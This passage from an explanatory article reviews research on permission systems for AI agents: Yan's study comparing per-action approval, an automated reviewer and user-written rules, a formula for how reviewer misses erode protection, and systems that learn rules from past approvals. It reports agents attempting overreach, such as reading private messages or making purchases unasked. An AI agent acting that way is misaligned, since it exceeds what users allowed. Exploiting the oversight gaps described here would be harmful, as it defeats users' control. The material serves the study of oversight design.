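| Read bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

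Excluding the airport call, people approved 32% of prompts for overreach when they had to approve every action (66 of 204), 40% with the automated reviewer (105 of 264) and 61% with their own rules (102 of 168). The order stays the same and the gap between the first and last groups hardly changes, so the result doesn't depend on this one questionable label.

Some of the other approvals may also reflect what people wanted. But participants with rules approved 24 of the 56 prompts they received for kinds of overreach they had earlier said the assistant should never carry out. Almost half of these participants approved at least one. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or approved without thinking it through.

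Yan randomly assigned only the initial participants to the three groups, then recruited more people for the group with rules because it was smaller. Those later recruits made up more than half of that group's 35 participants. In the initial sample alone, the rules written by 16 people still blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and 19.0 points less than the reviewer. The late recruitment therefore probably didn't create the difference, though 16 people are too few to measure it precisely.

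The comparison also favors the automated reviewer, which correctly passed all seven overreach actions to the user, along with three necessary ones. A person had therefore approved every overreach action that ran in that group. Let *m* be the share of overreach that a less accurate reviewer would run without asking, and *a* the share that people approve when asked. The share blocked is then

(1 − *m*)(1 − *a*).

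In the study, *m* was zero and *a* was 46.1%. If the reviewer had missed 17% of the overreach and people had answered as before, the system would have blocked about 45% of it instead of 53.9%. At a miss rate of about 27%, it would have done no better than the users' rules. Yan's reviewer could only run an action or ask, whereas the reviewers in products such as Claude Code can block an action themselves.

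Yan is also the study's only author, and the analyses of which rules people chose and how they answered the prompts were exploratory. The participants had no money or private messages at stake. The session was too short to show whether people tire of their "ask" rules or learn to write better ones after a few weeks. The study is good evidence that giving ordinary users four broad switches doesn't by itself protect them, but it doesn't show how narrower rules would perform.

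### Learning narrower rules from past answers

A system could instead build rules from decisions the user has already made about particular actions, but it is hard to know how far to extend each decision. If the bookkeeper approves a payment of EUR 1,840 to the supplier's saved account, that decision is consistent with at least four rules.

| Rule that fits the approval | What it would allow next month |
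|---|---|
| This payment only | Nothing |
| Up to EUR 1,840 to this account | A smaller or equal bill from the same supplier |
| Up to EUR 1,840 to any saved payee | A payment to the wrong supplier |
| Any payment up to EUR 1,840 | A payment to the thief |

Each rule in the table is at least as broad as the one above it. A single approval gives no reason to prefer one rule over another, so either the user has to choose or the software has to guess.

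Conleash, the permission system presented in *Options, Not Clicks*, leaves more of this choice to the user. According to Yan's summary, it reuses an approval only within stated limits on the tool and its arguments. If the bookkeeper chose the second rule in the table, next month's bill would go through without a prompt as long as it was no higher. The rule would not cover a transfer to the thief's account.

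Janus, which Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues presented in July 2026, includes an assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not suit a later one. For instance, the bookkeeper might accept "pay this supplier automatically" in March and regret it in May, when the supplier bills for goods that never arrived.

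Wu and colleagues (2026) go further and predict users' decisions about access to their data from a limited set of earlier choices. Michael and Roesner count this as one of several attempts to reduce how much users have to specify. They note that the system offers a fixed list of permission options, like those on phones, and aims only to stop sensitive data from reaching outsiders. It would therefore not decide whether the bookkeeper's agent may send money.

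A prediction can also be no better than the decisions it learns from. Someone who told Yan's assistant never to read private messages and then approved its request to read them has given the software two conflicting examples. If it learns from the approval, it may treat a careless decision as lasting permission.

Yan suggests using repeated answers only to propose a narrower rule, which the user then confirms. After several approved messages to one person, for example, the software could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about new recipients. It could also show examples of what a rule would cover and estimate how many prompts it would produce. For actions that can be undone, Yan proposes a short countdown in which the user can cancel. A countdown would not suit the bookkeeper's transfer, because if the bookkeeper looked away, the money would go out without anyone's approval.
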